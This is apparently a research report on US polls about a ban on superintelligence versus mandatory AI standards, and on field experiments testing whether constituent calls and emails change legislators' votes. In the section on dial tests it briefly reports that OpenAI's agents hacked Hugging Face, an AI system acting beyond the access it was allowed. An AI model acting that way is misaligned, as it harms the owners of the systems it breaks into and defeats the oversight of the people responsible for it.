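The ban that 21% chose would cover any model even slightly better than the best one available, not just superintelligence. Companies release several such models a year, so a voter who opposes building superintelligence but wants better chatbots would have reason to choose standards instead. When the Future of Life Institute asked specifically about superhuman AI, 64% chose a permanent or conditional ban, although the list also included more permissive answers. The type of system probably accounts for part of the difference, but the answer choices and the introduction respondents read may also contribute.

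The wording of the standards option also makes it attractive. It promises guardrails against AI evading human control, so a voter who fears that danger can choose this option and still get new models. Whether anyone can build such guardrails is disputed, and the institute's own report notes that researchers consider reliable shutdown an open problem. A voter who doubted that the standards would work might have chosen differently. The report says its central questions present regulation "with the counterargument attached", but none of the three pairings mentions a drawback of standards, such as slower progress or higher prices.

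The 82% agreed with a statement about what companies should do, not with a law. Someone could agree with that statement and also want standards to enforce it, because a standard that requires proof of control before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI amounts to a conditional ban. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% of voters agreed with the statement and also preferred standards to the ban, and many of them probably saw no conflict between the two answers.

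Questions that force a choice between standards and a ban also leave out the combination in the Sanders–Casar bill, which proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and licensing for other advanced AI. None of these polls asked whether people would want to add a ban on superintelligence if mandatory standards were already in place. The 21% figure is probably too low an estimate of that support. The 68% figure probably overstates how many people would still insist on the bill if Congress offered strong standards instead.

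### Experiments with different wordings

A wording experiment assigns people at random to versions of a question, which rules out the sample and the date as explanations for a difference. YouGov ran one in April 2023, soon after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on large AI systems. It divided 1,000 adult citizens among three versions:

- A bare question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development found 57% in support and 22% opposed.
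- A version that mentioned the letter and its fear of "profound risks to society and humanity" found 61% in support and 19% opposed.
- A version that added the critics' view, that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research, found 60% in support and 20% opposed.

With about 333 people per version, the margin of error for the difference between two versions is about 7 points, and more after weighting. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a 5-point one. YouGov varied only the arguments around the pause and did not offer a milder policy instead, a change that made a large difference in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

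Earlier the same month, YouGov had polled 20,810 adults using the version that mentioned the letter and the fears expressed in it, and 69% supported a pause. The 8-point gap between the two polls is larger than the gap between any two of the three versions. The cause is unclear, because the letter was older news by the second poll and the questions before the pause question had also changed.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults a similar question that month. Its question included a short statement from technology leaders who disagreed, mentioned only that "some" leaders had signed the letter, and offered a neutral answer option. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose it. It suggests that its more neutral wording explains the lower support. This is plausible, although it also used a different online panel.

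A stronger experiment for the current debate would ask a random third of a sample whether they support a ban on superintelligence, another third whether they prefer the ban to no regulation, and the remaining third whether they prefer it to mandatory standards. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

### Hearing both sides first

People who know little about a policy may stop supporting it once they hear a good argument against it. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to account for this by giving respondents a briefing, having them judge arguments for and against a proposal, and only then asking for their decision. Experts from each side review the material for accuracy and check that it contains the best arguments for their side.

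In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults went through this process. The domestic proposals covered deepfakes and AI that makes decisions in areas such as health care and hiring. The arguments against regulating decision-making AI, including that too much caution would hurt innovation, convinced 59% to 69% of respondents. But 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing, and 79% ended up supporting a government test of such programs before companies could use them.

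The proposal closest to a ban on superintelligence was an international treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which fire on targets without human control. After reading that such a treaty could give an advantage to enemies who kept the weapons, 74% still wanted one, down from 81% in March 2024. Among Republicans, 75% wanted one.

So support for strong AI rules can persist after people read good counterarguments. We don't know how much those arguments reduced support, because the programme had no comparison group that decided without reading them. Respondents also still gave a yes or no on each proposal in their final decision. A Maryland survey on superintelligence would need to offer standards as an alternative to a ban, as well as present arguments against a ban.

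### The race with China

The main argument against a ban is that China would go ahead anyway. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, by Tom Swartz of the polling firm Change Research, describes a poll that tested this argument directly, though for stricter rules rather than a ban. When 2,702 registered voters had to choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them, but Swartz gave no percentages.

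Many voters still care about the race, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats consider it important for the country to be the AI leader. Of the eight proposals that voters could support or oppose in the AI Policy Institute's survey, working with other countries on shared safety standards was the least popular, with 55% in support and 26% opposed. It was also the only one whose stated objection mentioned China, but that objection also raised foreign influence over US companies, so China may not have been what put people off.

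In an early randomised experiment, described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI showed people different messages about an arms race between the United States and China. Most of the messages did little to change people's preferences, but one reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. A well-chosen message can therefore have an effect, but this result may not carry over to a halt to civilian AI, because the experiment asked about military spending and public awareness of AI has grown a great deal since then.

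### Warnings and real incidents

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that a real incident persuades sceptics better than a warning does. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. In July, Engagious, a US message-testing firm, tried a script that cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants no longer found the catastrophic risks implausible.

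Most participants had not heard of the hack. If the same was true of the public, that would help explain why national polls barely moved after July. But comparing the two rounds does not isolate the effect of the story, because Engagious did not assign people at random to the two scripts and made other changes to the wording. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it dehumanises them, and added an acknowledgement that the risks sound like science fiction. Engagious also gives no numbers for the size of the change between the rounds.

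Participants supported the firm's six proposed measures, such as government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The six measures did not include a ban on superintelligence. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

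*Effective AI Outreach*, a report on a pilot study, claims much larger effects from written material. After about three minutes with texts on catastrophic risks, 79% of participants reported more concern and 80% reported more support for federal rules. Participants judged how their own views had changed, right after reading something meant to change them. Asking for their views before and after, with a control group that read about something else, would give a more reliable figure.

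### Agreement bias and unfamiliar terms

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, particularly if they have not thought about it before, which survey researchers call agreement bias, or acquiescence. This bias could have raised the AI Policy Institute's 82%, the 86% who wanted a guaranteed "off switch", and the 84% who wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control, because all three statements favor more caution. In the last one, respondents also read that the risk is serious before they are asked to agree. Researchers usually check for this bias by giving half the sample the opposite statement, for example that companies should be free to build smarter-than-human AI before they can show that they can control it.

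Most people agree with very general statements, almost regardless of the subject. In 2018, 83% of Americans agreed that the technology they were asked about "requires careful management", and GovAI found no significant difference between people who read about AI and people who read about robots. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, included in the consumer group Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 42% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, but they suggest different policies.

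*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) partly corrects for some people's tendency to agree with every statement. Its measure of support for slowing AI down includes one statement against such regulation, which lowers the score of people who agree with everything. Its measure of support for a ban has no opposing statement, and all three of its items begin "I support", including one on banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. Comparing the two scores could therefore make a ban look more popular relative to a slowdown than it is.

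Few pollsters check whether people know the word "superintelligence". Most define it for respondents, who then form an opinion on something they may have just heard of for the first time. Rethink Priorities warned that polls on AI risk could pick up such "pseudo-opinions". Answers can also be inconsistent. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, but when YouGov later asked about specific causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it.

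*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a newsletter article by secondraven, compares two polls from 2025. Ipsos found Americans split 42% to 41% on whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs, while Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. The article attributes the contrast to people having different things in mind when they read "AI". But the answer options may explain much of it more simply, since Pew also let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 38% did.

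In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, so ignorance does not seem to drive support for regulation. That result concerns regulation in general, and better-informed people could still differ over a ban.

Question order can also affect answers, though it doesn't always. If the AI Policy Institute's survey asked its questions in the printed order, voters read several that mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons or a loss of control before they reached the one about the ban. This may have raised support for both the ban and standards. But when YouGov asked about AI ending the human race in two polls with very different earlier questions, 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned both times.

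### Who pays for the poll

A poll's sponsor can influence the result through the wording of the options and the choice of headline, without falsifying any answers. The AI Policy Institute writes its own questionnaires. *New Polling*, its release on an earlier survey, quotes an official of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, saying "we need AI legislation now". In the June survey, the policy closest to that aim came with a list of the dangers it would address. The institute's report also calls its temporary ban an "outright ban", which makes standards look like the moderate choice.

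The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* claims "majority support" for data centres with guardrails, but that support was 47% when the alternative was a local ban. The 73% figure comes from a question that offered a choice between data centres with and without guardrails, with no option to refuse the data centre. The institute publishes its full question wordings, so outsiders can check such claims. It also paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023 with identical wording, and the results were similar. This supports the quality of the institute's panel but is not evidence that the wording was fair.

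Other advocates have the same incentives. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, led a campaign against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 50% of Republicans opposed the ban, while 68% agreed that Congress should not stop states from regulating, because this could weaken protections for children online. Including the reason in the question raised opposition by up to 18 points. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported on a survey commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists' groups, which found AI guardrails more popular than US technological leadership over China. Engagious judged the arguments in its "techno-optimistic" script weak, but AI companies might have written a better one.

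Firms close to the industry also commission polls. Axios' *Data centers are a proxy* (2026) reports on one by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises leading AI companies, which found in June that opposition to data centres was not yet a majority view. Later that month the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which has no obvious stake, began the survey in which 61% of respondents opposed new data centres in their own area. The two polls used different questions, so the gap does not prove that either was biased, but a company or campaigner could quote whichever result supported their position.

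### Results that hold across wordings

Support for government oversight of advanced AI appears under many wordings, so it is unlikely to come from a flaw in any one question. The AI Policy Institute tried eight wordings, some of which included the opponents' case, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The Maryland respondents backed tests and audits after hearing both sides. Opinion is also steadier over time than the term "pseudo-opinions" would suggest. The Pew Research Center asked Americans the same question each summer from 2023 to 2026, and between 50% and 52% said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited.

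The argument addresses only flaws that the questions do not share. They could share some because the institute put its eight wordings in one survey, and both it and the Maryland researchers recruited people through Cint, a supplier of online panels. There is also much less evidence on a ban than on oversight. Support for a pause exceeded opposition in all of the 2023 wordings, and the institute's temporary ban was much more popular than no regulation, but only the June pairing compared a ban with mandatory standards. The Quinnipiac and CBS polls also found slowing down more popular than stopping, but none of the three asked people to choose between standards and a ban limited to superintelligence.

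## Randomised experiments on whether contact changes legislators' votes

Polls can show which AI policy voters prefer, but not whether hearing about that preference would change a legislator's vote. Political scientists have tested whether contact changes votes on other issues, using field experiments in state legislatures. In two of them, calls and emails from constituents raised support for a bill by an estimated 12 and 20 percentage points, enough to decide many close votes. But both experiments were small, and several experiments with other kinds of contact found no effect.

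### Emails in New Hampshire

Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, published the earlier of the two experiments in 2009. He worked with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. According to Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, Bergan randomly assigned 120 state legislators to a treatment or a control group. The coalition's email software let it ask supporters to write only to legislators in the treatment group. The state's legislature has 424 seats, so the experiment covered just over a quarter of them, although Magee describes the 120 as the whole legislature. The result may not hold for the other members, especially if the coalition left out legislators who had already made up their minds.

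Bergan (2023) recalled in *Ask the expert* that the emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. Legislators in the treatment group received an average of about three emails each, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of this research written partly for people who campaign on AI safety. Even three emails may stand out to a New Hampshire legislator, who has only about 3,000 constituents and may get little other mail about a bill.

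An experiment on 120 people cannot measure an effect precisely. If n₁ legislators receive the treatment and a share p₁ of them vote yes, while n₀ do not receive it and a share p₀ vote yes, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀) / n₀).

The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Suppose each group had 60 legislators, and 60% of the treated group and 40% of the control group voted yes. The estimated effect would be 20 points, with a standard error of √(0.24 / 60 + 0.24 / 60), or about 9 points, and a range of about 2 to 38 points. Adjusting for party and past votes can narrow that range somewhat. But an experiment of this size can provide good evidence that emails had some effect without showing whether it was 5 points or 30.

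### Phone calls in Michigan

Bergan suspected that phone calls would work better than emails, because legislators had told pollsters that they paid more attention to calls and visits. He wrote this in the conclusion of the 2009 paper, which Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) reproduces. He got a chance to test the idea in 2011, when a non-profit, the School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan, let two researchers build an experiment into its campaign for a bill that would make every school district adopt an anti-bullying policy.

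In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to a control group or to one of three groups meant to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls. To keep the groups alike, they first sorted legislators by party, chamber, education committee membership, sponsorship of the bill, their vote on an earlier anti-bullying bill and how Republican their district was. A consulting firm then phoned constituents, told them about a student who had died after older pupils assaulted him, and offered to connect them immediately to their legislator's office to ask for a yes vote. The firm spread the calls evenly over two weeks.

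Legislators in the three groups that received calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill on final passage than legislators in the control group. *Writing Your Representatives* describes this result as statistically significant. If that means at the usual 5% level, the standard error was at most about 6 points. It is unlikely to have been much smaller with only 148 legislators, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to more than 20 points. Because of this uncertainty, the gap between 12 points in Michigan and 20 in New Hampshire is not evidence that emails work better than calls.

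The firm connected only people who agreed to ask for a yes vote, so the legislators heard only from supporters. The experiment therefore shows that legislators responded to organised supporters, and the firm would probably have produced similar calls in a district where most people opposed the bill. Bergan and Cole note that constituent contacts are not an unbiased sample of opinion. A campaign for a ban on superintelligence could use the same method whether 21% or 68% of voters supported the ban.

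Bergan and Cole also tested whether the effect depended on any of ten characteristics, including party, sex, the closeness of the last election and whether the legislator was serving a final term. Only party produced a statistically significant difference. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by luck, and the party difference stopped being significant once they corrected for the number of tests. Legislators who cannot run again have less reason to fear voters, but a group of 148 contains too few of them to show whether they respond less.

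### Why the Michigan study cannot show whether more calls help

The experiment was too small to support Bergan's claim, in an article for a London School of Economics blog, that further calls made no difference once a legislator had received any. Assuming that the 148 legislators were split evenly into four groups of 37 and that about 80% of each group voted yes, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be √(2 × 0.16 / 37), or about 9 percentage points. The 65-call and 22-call groups would have had to differ by about 18 points for the difference to be statistically significant, which is more than the estimated effect of getting calls at all.

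The data are compatible with a flat effect, with one that rises from 9 points at 22 calls to 15 points at 65, and even with a decline. *Writing Your Representatives* reports a lower estimate for the 65-call group than for the other two, though not significantly so. Bergan and Cole got much the same result when they used the actual number of calls instead of the target, but this adds no legislators and so does little to show which pattern is right.

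The experiment also tested a narrow range of call volumes. No group had a target between 0 and 22 calls, so the experiment cannot show whether two or three would have been enough, and no group had hundreds. Bergan reasonably suggests that the effect could be flat because state legislators rarely hear from constituents on most bills, so a handful of calls already stands out. But a campaign would be wrong to cite Michigan as proof that 20 calls do as much as 65, because the experiment only failed to detect a difference.

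### District opinion in New Mexico

A legislator who wants to follow public opinion would learn more from a survey than from calls by one side. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, tested whether survey results change votes. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in the summer of 2008, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents' opinion than those who didn't receive the results.

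Legislators were chosen at random to see the survey, so the extra agreement in the informed group is evidence of responsiveness and not just congruence. The survey results could also favour either a yes or a no vote, whereas the callers in Michigan all asked for a yes. Butler and Nickerson concluded that legislators want to be more responsive than they normally are, and can be if they have solid information.

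The size of that extra agreement is uncertain because New Mexico's legislature has only 112 seats. Even if all 112 legislators took part and about half of each group voted with their districts, the standard error would be more than 9 points. The survey was more precise. It averaged about 150 respondents in each of the state's 70 House districts, for a margin of error of about 8 points. That margin is wide, but a legislator could still tell whether 35% or 65% of her constituents supported a proposal.

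### Experiments that found no effect

Later attempts to inform legislators had less success. In two field experiments reported in the *British Journal of Political Science*, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 state legislators to look at an online dashboard of opinion in their districts. Only 11% opened it, despite repeated efforts to reach them. Those who did were no better afterwards at estimating what their constituents thought. Kalla and Porter measured knowledge of opinion rather than votes, but legislators can hardly follow survey results they have not absorbed.

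Low readership shrinks the measured effect, because researchers normally compare everyone they tried to reach with everyone they did not. If reading the data changed votes by 20 percentage points but only 11% of legislators read it, the average effect across the treatment group would be about 2 points. An experiment would need thousands of legislators to detect that reliably.

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether professional lobbyists could persuade state legislators. Between 2016 and 2018, they ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two unnamed state legislatures. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators factual information about bills or budget items already moving through the legislature.

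In a southern state, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed a random group of legislators in person on four of sixteen veterans' bills. A legislative staffer gave the same information to a different random group. In a northern state, a private college's lobbyist emailed legislators a research report on one of two education programmes. The lobbyist did this again the next year and also sent a copy by post. In the last experiment, the president of a colleges' trade association emailed legislators about student aid. Since budget items do not get separate votes, the researchers counted how many legislators tweeted their support.

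| Who informed legislators | Legislators in the experiment | Outcome | Control group | Informed group | Adjusted effect in points, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, 2016 | 81 | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| Legislative staffer, 2016 | The same 81 | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 26.7% | 4.0 (−2.1 to 10.1) |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | 210 | Tweeting support | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
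| College lobbyist, 2017 | 206 | Tweeting support | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| Trade association president, 2018 | 196 | Tweeting support | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The staffer's result shows how much an estimate can depend on the analysis. The staffer had 29 legislators and four bills for each, which makes 116 chances to cosponsor, and legislators took 26.7% of them. The control group took 16.3% of 1,084 chances. The raw difference is 10.4 points, and the formula above gives a standard error of

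√(0.267 × 0.733 / 116 + 0.163 × 0.837 / 1,084) = √(0.00169 + 0.00013) ≈ 0.043,

or 4.3 points. The 95% range would be about 2 to 19 points, so the staffer seems to have had a clear effect.

But the formula treats the 116 chances as independent, although one legislator accounts for four of them. The random draw also happened to assign the staffer a disproportionate share of two bills that were popular anyway. When Camp and colleagues adjusted for differences between bills and for repeated observations of the same legislator, the estimate fell to 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is not statistically significant. They nevertheless conclude that the staffer's information was influential and the lobbyists' was not. An experiment the year before, in which the same staffer raised cosponsorship by about 5 points, gives some support to the first half of that conclusion. The evidence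 for a difference between the staffer and the advocate is weaker, because the two adjusted estimates differ by only about 5 points, with a standard error of nearly 4.

The tweet experiments rule out large effects on tweeting, but they may not rule out much else. In 2016, legislators tweeted support in 3 of 210 cases with the research report and 6 of 210 without it. Everyone in the first two northern experiments was asked to tweet, so these tested only whether a research report added anything to the request. In 2018, the control group heard nothing from the trade association's president, but no legislator in either group tweeted. With only 96 treated legislators, the true rate of tweeting after treatment could still be as high as about 3%.

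None of the four experiments used ordinary constituents, but a 2020 field experiment by Yan did, and it is the closest to a replication of the Michigan study. According to Camp and colleagues' summary, a call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. *Writing Your Representatives* omits Yan's work and counts only the New Hampshire and Michigan studies as randomised trials of messages to legislators. There appears to be no meta-analysis, and a pooled average would be hard to interpret because the trials are few and differ in their bills and treatments.

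### What could explain the different results

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the experiments tested different messengers and messages. A constituent who calls about a bill shows a legislator that at least one voter cares about it, while a lobbyist with a research report tells her what the bill does, and she knows who is paying for the report. Votes and tweets are also different outcomes, since a legislator normally has to vote when a bill comes to the floor, but very few tweet about a budget item however they feel about it. The four lobbying experiments are therefore not four failures to replicate the Michigan experiment.

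Legislators' uncertainty about public opinion could explain why New Mexico's survey results mattered. Suppose a legislator guesses that 50% of her district supports a proposal, and a survey of 150 people, with a standard error of about 4 points, then puts support at 62%. If her guess was vague, with a standard error of 12 points, she should give the survey a weight of 12² / (12² + 4²), or 90%, and revise her estimate to about 61%. If her guess had a standard error of only 3 points, she should give the survey a weight of 36% and revise her estimate to about 54%. This assumes that she trusts the survey, which Kalla and Porter's results give some reason to doubt. Research on legislators' misjudgements of their constituents' views also suggests that many are less well informed than they believe.

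Contact has more room to matter on bills that attract little publicity, as Bergan noted about his own result. The press gave anti-bullying legislation little coverage and the parties had not taken clear positions on it. He expected smaller effects on better-known and more polarised issues. Legislators also faced little competing pressure. The alliance and its partners did little other campaigning apart from some direct lobbying, though Bergan and Cole mention at least one conservative Christian group on the other side.

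Weak party pressure is a less certain explanation. Legislators whose leaders have told them how to vote may pay less attention to callers, but the wider evidence is mixed. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka 2025) compared 4,192 roll-call votes on 33 state laws with the results of referendums on the same laws. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time. Their own ideology explained their votes best and constituents' opinion came second, but Matsusaka found no reliable connection between party pressure and agreement with constituents. That result is about agreement rather than the effect of contact, so party pressure could still reduce the effect of a phone call.

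Some legislators in the northern state may never have seen the emails, although at least some offices read them. Camp and colleagues got replies, including form letters of thanks and a note that a senator who had been ill would see the message later. Unseen messages do not explain the result in the southern state, where the veterans' advocate met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and still had no detectable effect.

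Publication bias could also make the New Hampshire and Michigan effects look larger than they are. Suppose emails raise support by 5 points and researchers run many experiments with a standard error of 9 points. Only about 8% of those experiments would find a statistically significant increase, and each would report at least 17.6 points, more than three times the true effect. If journals published only the significant results, readers would see only large effects. This could happen without any dishonesty, and we would expect small published experiments to show large effects whether or not the true effect is zero.

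Camp and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt, which statisticians call the piranha problem. Party leaders, lobbyists, journalists, donors and constituents all try to influence legislators. If each of them could independently shift votes by 10 or 20 points, legislators' positions would be far less stable than they are. Most attempts must therefore fail. On this view, the calls in Michigan may have worked because nobody else was trying very hard to influence the legislators.

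Constituent contact seems likely to shift legislators' votes on a little-known bill by a few points, given the Michigan and New Hampshire results and the hint of a similar effect in Yan's, but effects of 12 to 20 points seem unlikely to be the general rule. A shift of a few points can change the outcome only when the vote is close.

### From state bills to a ban on superintelligence

There appears to be no published experiment, in Congress or a state legislature, on whether constituent contact changes legislators' votes on AI. Such experiments are possible in Congress. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports one with 191 congressional offices, though it measured donors' access rather than votes. For now, any estimate of how calls could affect votes on a superintelligence ban has to rely on evidence from other issues, mostly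 in smaller legislatures.

Members of Congress get far more messages than state legislators. *Writing Your Representatives* cites a figure of 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week for a typical member in 2013. At that rate, the largest treatment in Michigan, 65 calls over two weeks, would have increased a member's contacts by 2% or 3%. A campaign could make more calls, but no experiment shows how many it would need, and numbers alone may not help. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a survey of state legislators, found that message volume had no effect on their responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on their responses to less prominent ones. The proposed explanation is that an extra email now costs almost nothing to generate, so legislators judge messages by whether they trust the source.

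*Writing Your Representatives* nevertheless estimates that changing the outcome of one vote takes a median of 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress, with a 90% range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million. Spread over 535 members, 2.2 million would be about 4,100 messages each. The congressional figure comes from scaling up the state results for population and then doubling the number of messages to allow for the greater attention Congress receives. It therefore assumes that the effect in state legislatures carries over to Congress, which is the point in dispute. It is also an average over many votes, and would be far too low for a bill that starts well short of a majority.

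A ban on superintelligence also differs from an anti-bullying bill in who supports and opposes it. Its sponsors in Congress are on the left, President Trump rejects it, and AI companies have a lot of money at stake. If supporters called legislators, opponents could organise calls of their own. Neither the New Hampshire nor the Michigan experiment tested what happens when both sides mobilise, and the effects of their calls might largely cancel out.

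Legislators who already oppose a ban may also dismiss the people who call for one. Bergan and two colleagues asked elected local officials across the country to judge a made-up email about the minimum wage. Officials rated a writer who disagreed with them as less informed, less sincere and less representative of the community, and were more likely to suspect that the email was a form letter. They rated the writer's understanding of the issue more highly when the email cited a study. Bergan and his colleagues did not measure votes, but the result suggests that calls from constituents would have the most effect on members who have no firm view on AI.

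Contact could matter here mainly because most members probably have no reliable measure of local support for a ban, since national polls cannot show opinion in a single district. The New Mexico legislators were in a similar position before the survey. Anyone repeating that experiment would have to choose which question to ask. Many members would be told that their districts want a ban if the survey asked only about the Sanders–Casar proposal, but most would be told the opposite if it asked voters to choose between a temporary ban and mandatory standards. A member who learned that both results came from similar voters might reasonably ignore them.

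Studies of Congress without random assignment disagree about whether public attention makes members follow their constituents more closely. In *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade?*, Lee, Pomirchy and Schonfeld tracked members' positions on the North American Free Trade Agreement before the House vote of November 1993. They found no evidence that members changed position as their constituents' opinions shifted, although the agreement was one of the best-known bills of its time. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2023) examined 647 House roll calls from 2005 to 2018. Representatives who received more money from groups opposed to their constituents' position were more likely to vote against those constituents. This link was stronger when disasters or mass shootings had pushed politics out of the news.

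The two findings are compatible. News coverage may make it riskier for members to side with a donor against their districts, even if small shifts in opinion do not change members' minds. If so, a prominent fight over superintelligence would help constituents in general but make any single call less important.

The calls in Michigan and the emails in New Hampshire reached legislators who were about to vote. Nobody randomised whether a committee chair heard from constituents before deciding whether to hold a hearing. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has not reached a vote in either chamber, but at this stage supporters can ask members to cosponsor it. The two experiments with veterans' bills measured cosponsorship. A legislative staffer's briefings increased it in the first, but personal visits from a well-connected advocate made no detectable difference in the second.

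## Studies of how lawmakers and their staff learn what constituents want

Staff answer most calls and emails to a member of Congress, and they decide what the member hears about those messages. They record the messages carefully, but studies of congressional staff and state politicians find that both groups often misjudge what constituents want. The errors can be large enough that they mistake a clear majority for a minority. Lawmakers and their staff could therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate their constituents' support for a ban on superintelligence.

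### What an office does with a message

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed senior congressional aides in 2016 and interviewed 18 of them the next year. All 18 were chiefs of staff, who run an office, or legislative directors, who manage its policy work and brief the member. The aides said that offices generally log every call, email, letter and fax in a database. Staff sort these by issue and can report how many people contacted the office about a bill and which side they took. For example, offices used these counts to track support and opposition during the 2017 attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act.

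The counts reach the member mainly through staff's vote recommendations, which often include them, and through weekly planning meetings, where staff go over the issues that brought in the most messages. A call about superintelligence would therefore usually reach the member as part of a total. Staff can easily count a caller who names a bill and a position, but they may put a general worry about AI in a broader category. Constituents often get a standard reply on the subject, so a reply is little evidence that the member heard about the message.

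Over 80% of the aides in the survey said that constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important in their advice. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that works with congressional offices, got similar answers. More than 90% of staff in its surveys said contact from constituents would be important in deciding an office's position, and nearly half said their office had moved resources from other work to deal with messages. These surveys don't measure how members vote, and few aides would tell a researcher that they ignore voters. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues tried to check for this by asking aides what other offices had used to persuade them. The answers largely matched what aides said was important to them, but they also came from staff.

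### Who wrote the letter

Staff also told the foundation that individually written messages have more influence than form messages, in which many people send the same text. This makes sense if the effort put into a message indicates how much the sender cares. A campaign that gives supporters a finished email gets more messages, but each one probably has less influence.

In an experiment in the 2016 survey, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked aides to imagine that their office had received 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill. They randomly varied whether the letters had similar wording and whether the writers called themselves employees of a large local company, constituents, or members of a non-profit citizens' group. Of the aides who read about company employees, 62% thought the letters very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% of those who read about ordinary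 constituents and 29% of those who read about the citizens' group. More than a third of the aides who read about the citizens' group called the letters "not at all representative".

Employees of one company don't obviously represent a district better than other residents, though staff may think of the jobs at stake. The size of the 28-point gap between employees and ordinary constituents is uncertain because each condition had only 17 to 36 aides. With 25 in each, the standard error would be about 14 points and the 95% range would be about 1 to 55 points. Aides were not statistically significantly more likely to say they would mention the employees' letters to the member. The experiment focused on who wrote the letters, so it doesn't show how much staff discount identical wording.

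The result suggests that letters naming an organisation that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence may get the least trust. AI companies could ask their employees to write, but only in districts where they have offices.

Text generators make it possible to send letters that look personal with little effort. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, some written by people and some by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Legislators answered the machine-written emails only about 2 percentage points less often. This suggests that many offices could not reliably tell them apart, and language models have improved greatly since. However, the experiment measured replies rather than votes, and an office can send a standard reply to a letter it gives no weight.

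If staff cannot recognise automated letters, they may trust all written messages less, including those from real constituents. However, several aides in the 2017 interviews said they could tell whether a message came from someone in the district. Office visits are also much harder to automate than emails.

### Errors about constituents' opinions

Broockman and Skovron collected 3,765 surveys from state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014 for *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018). They asked what percentage of people in the respondent's district would agree with various policies, then compared the answers with estimates of district opinion from a very large national survey. In the table, a negative error means politicians underestimated support.

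| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Democrats' average error in points | Republicans' average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | −32 | −42 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | −13 | −26 |
| Same-sex marriage (2014) | 57% | −2 | −15 |
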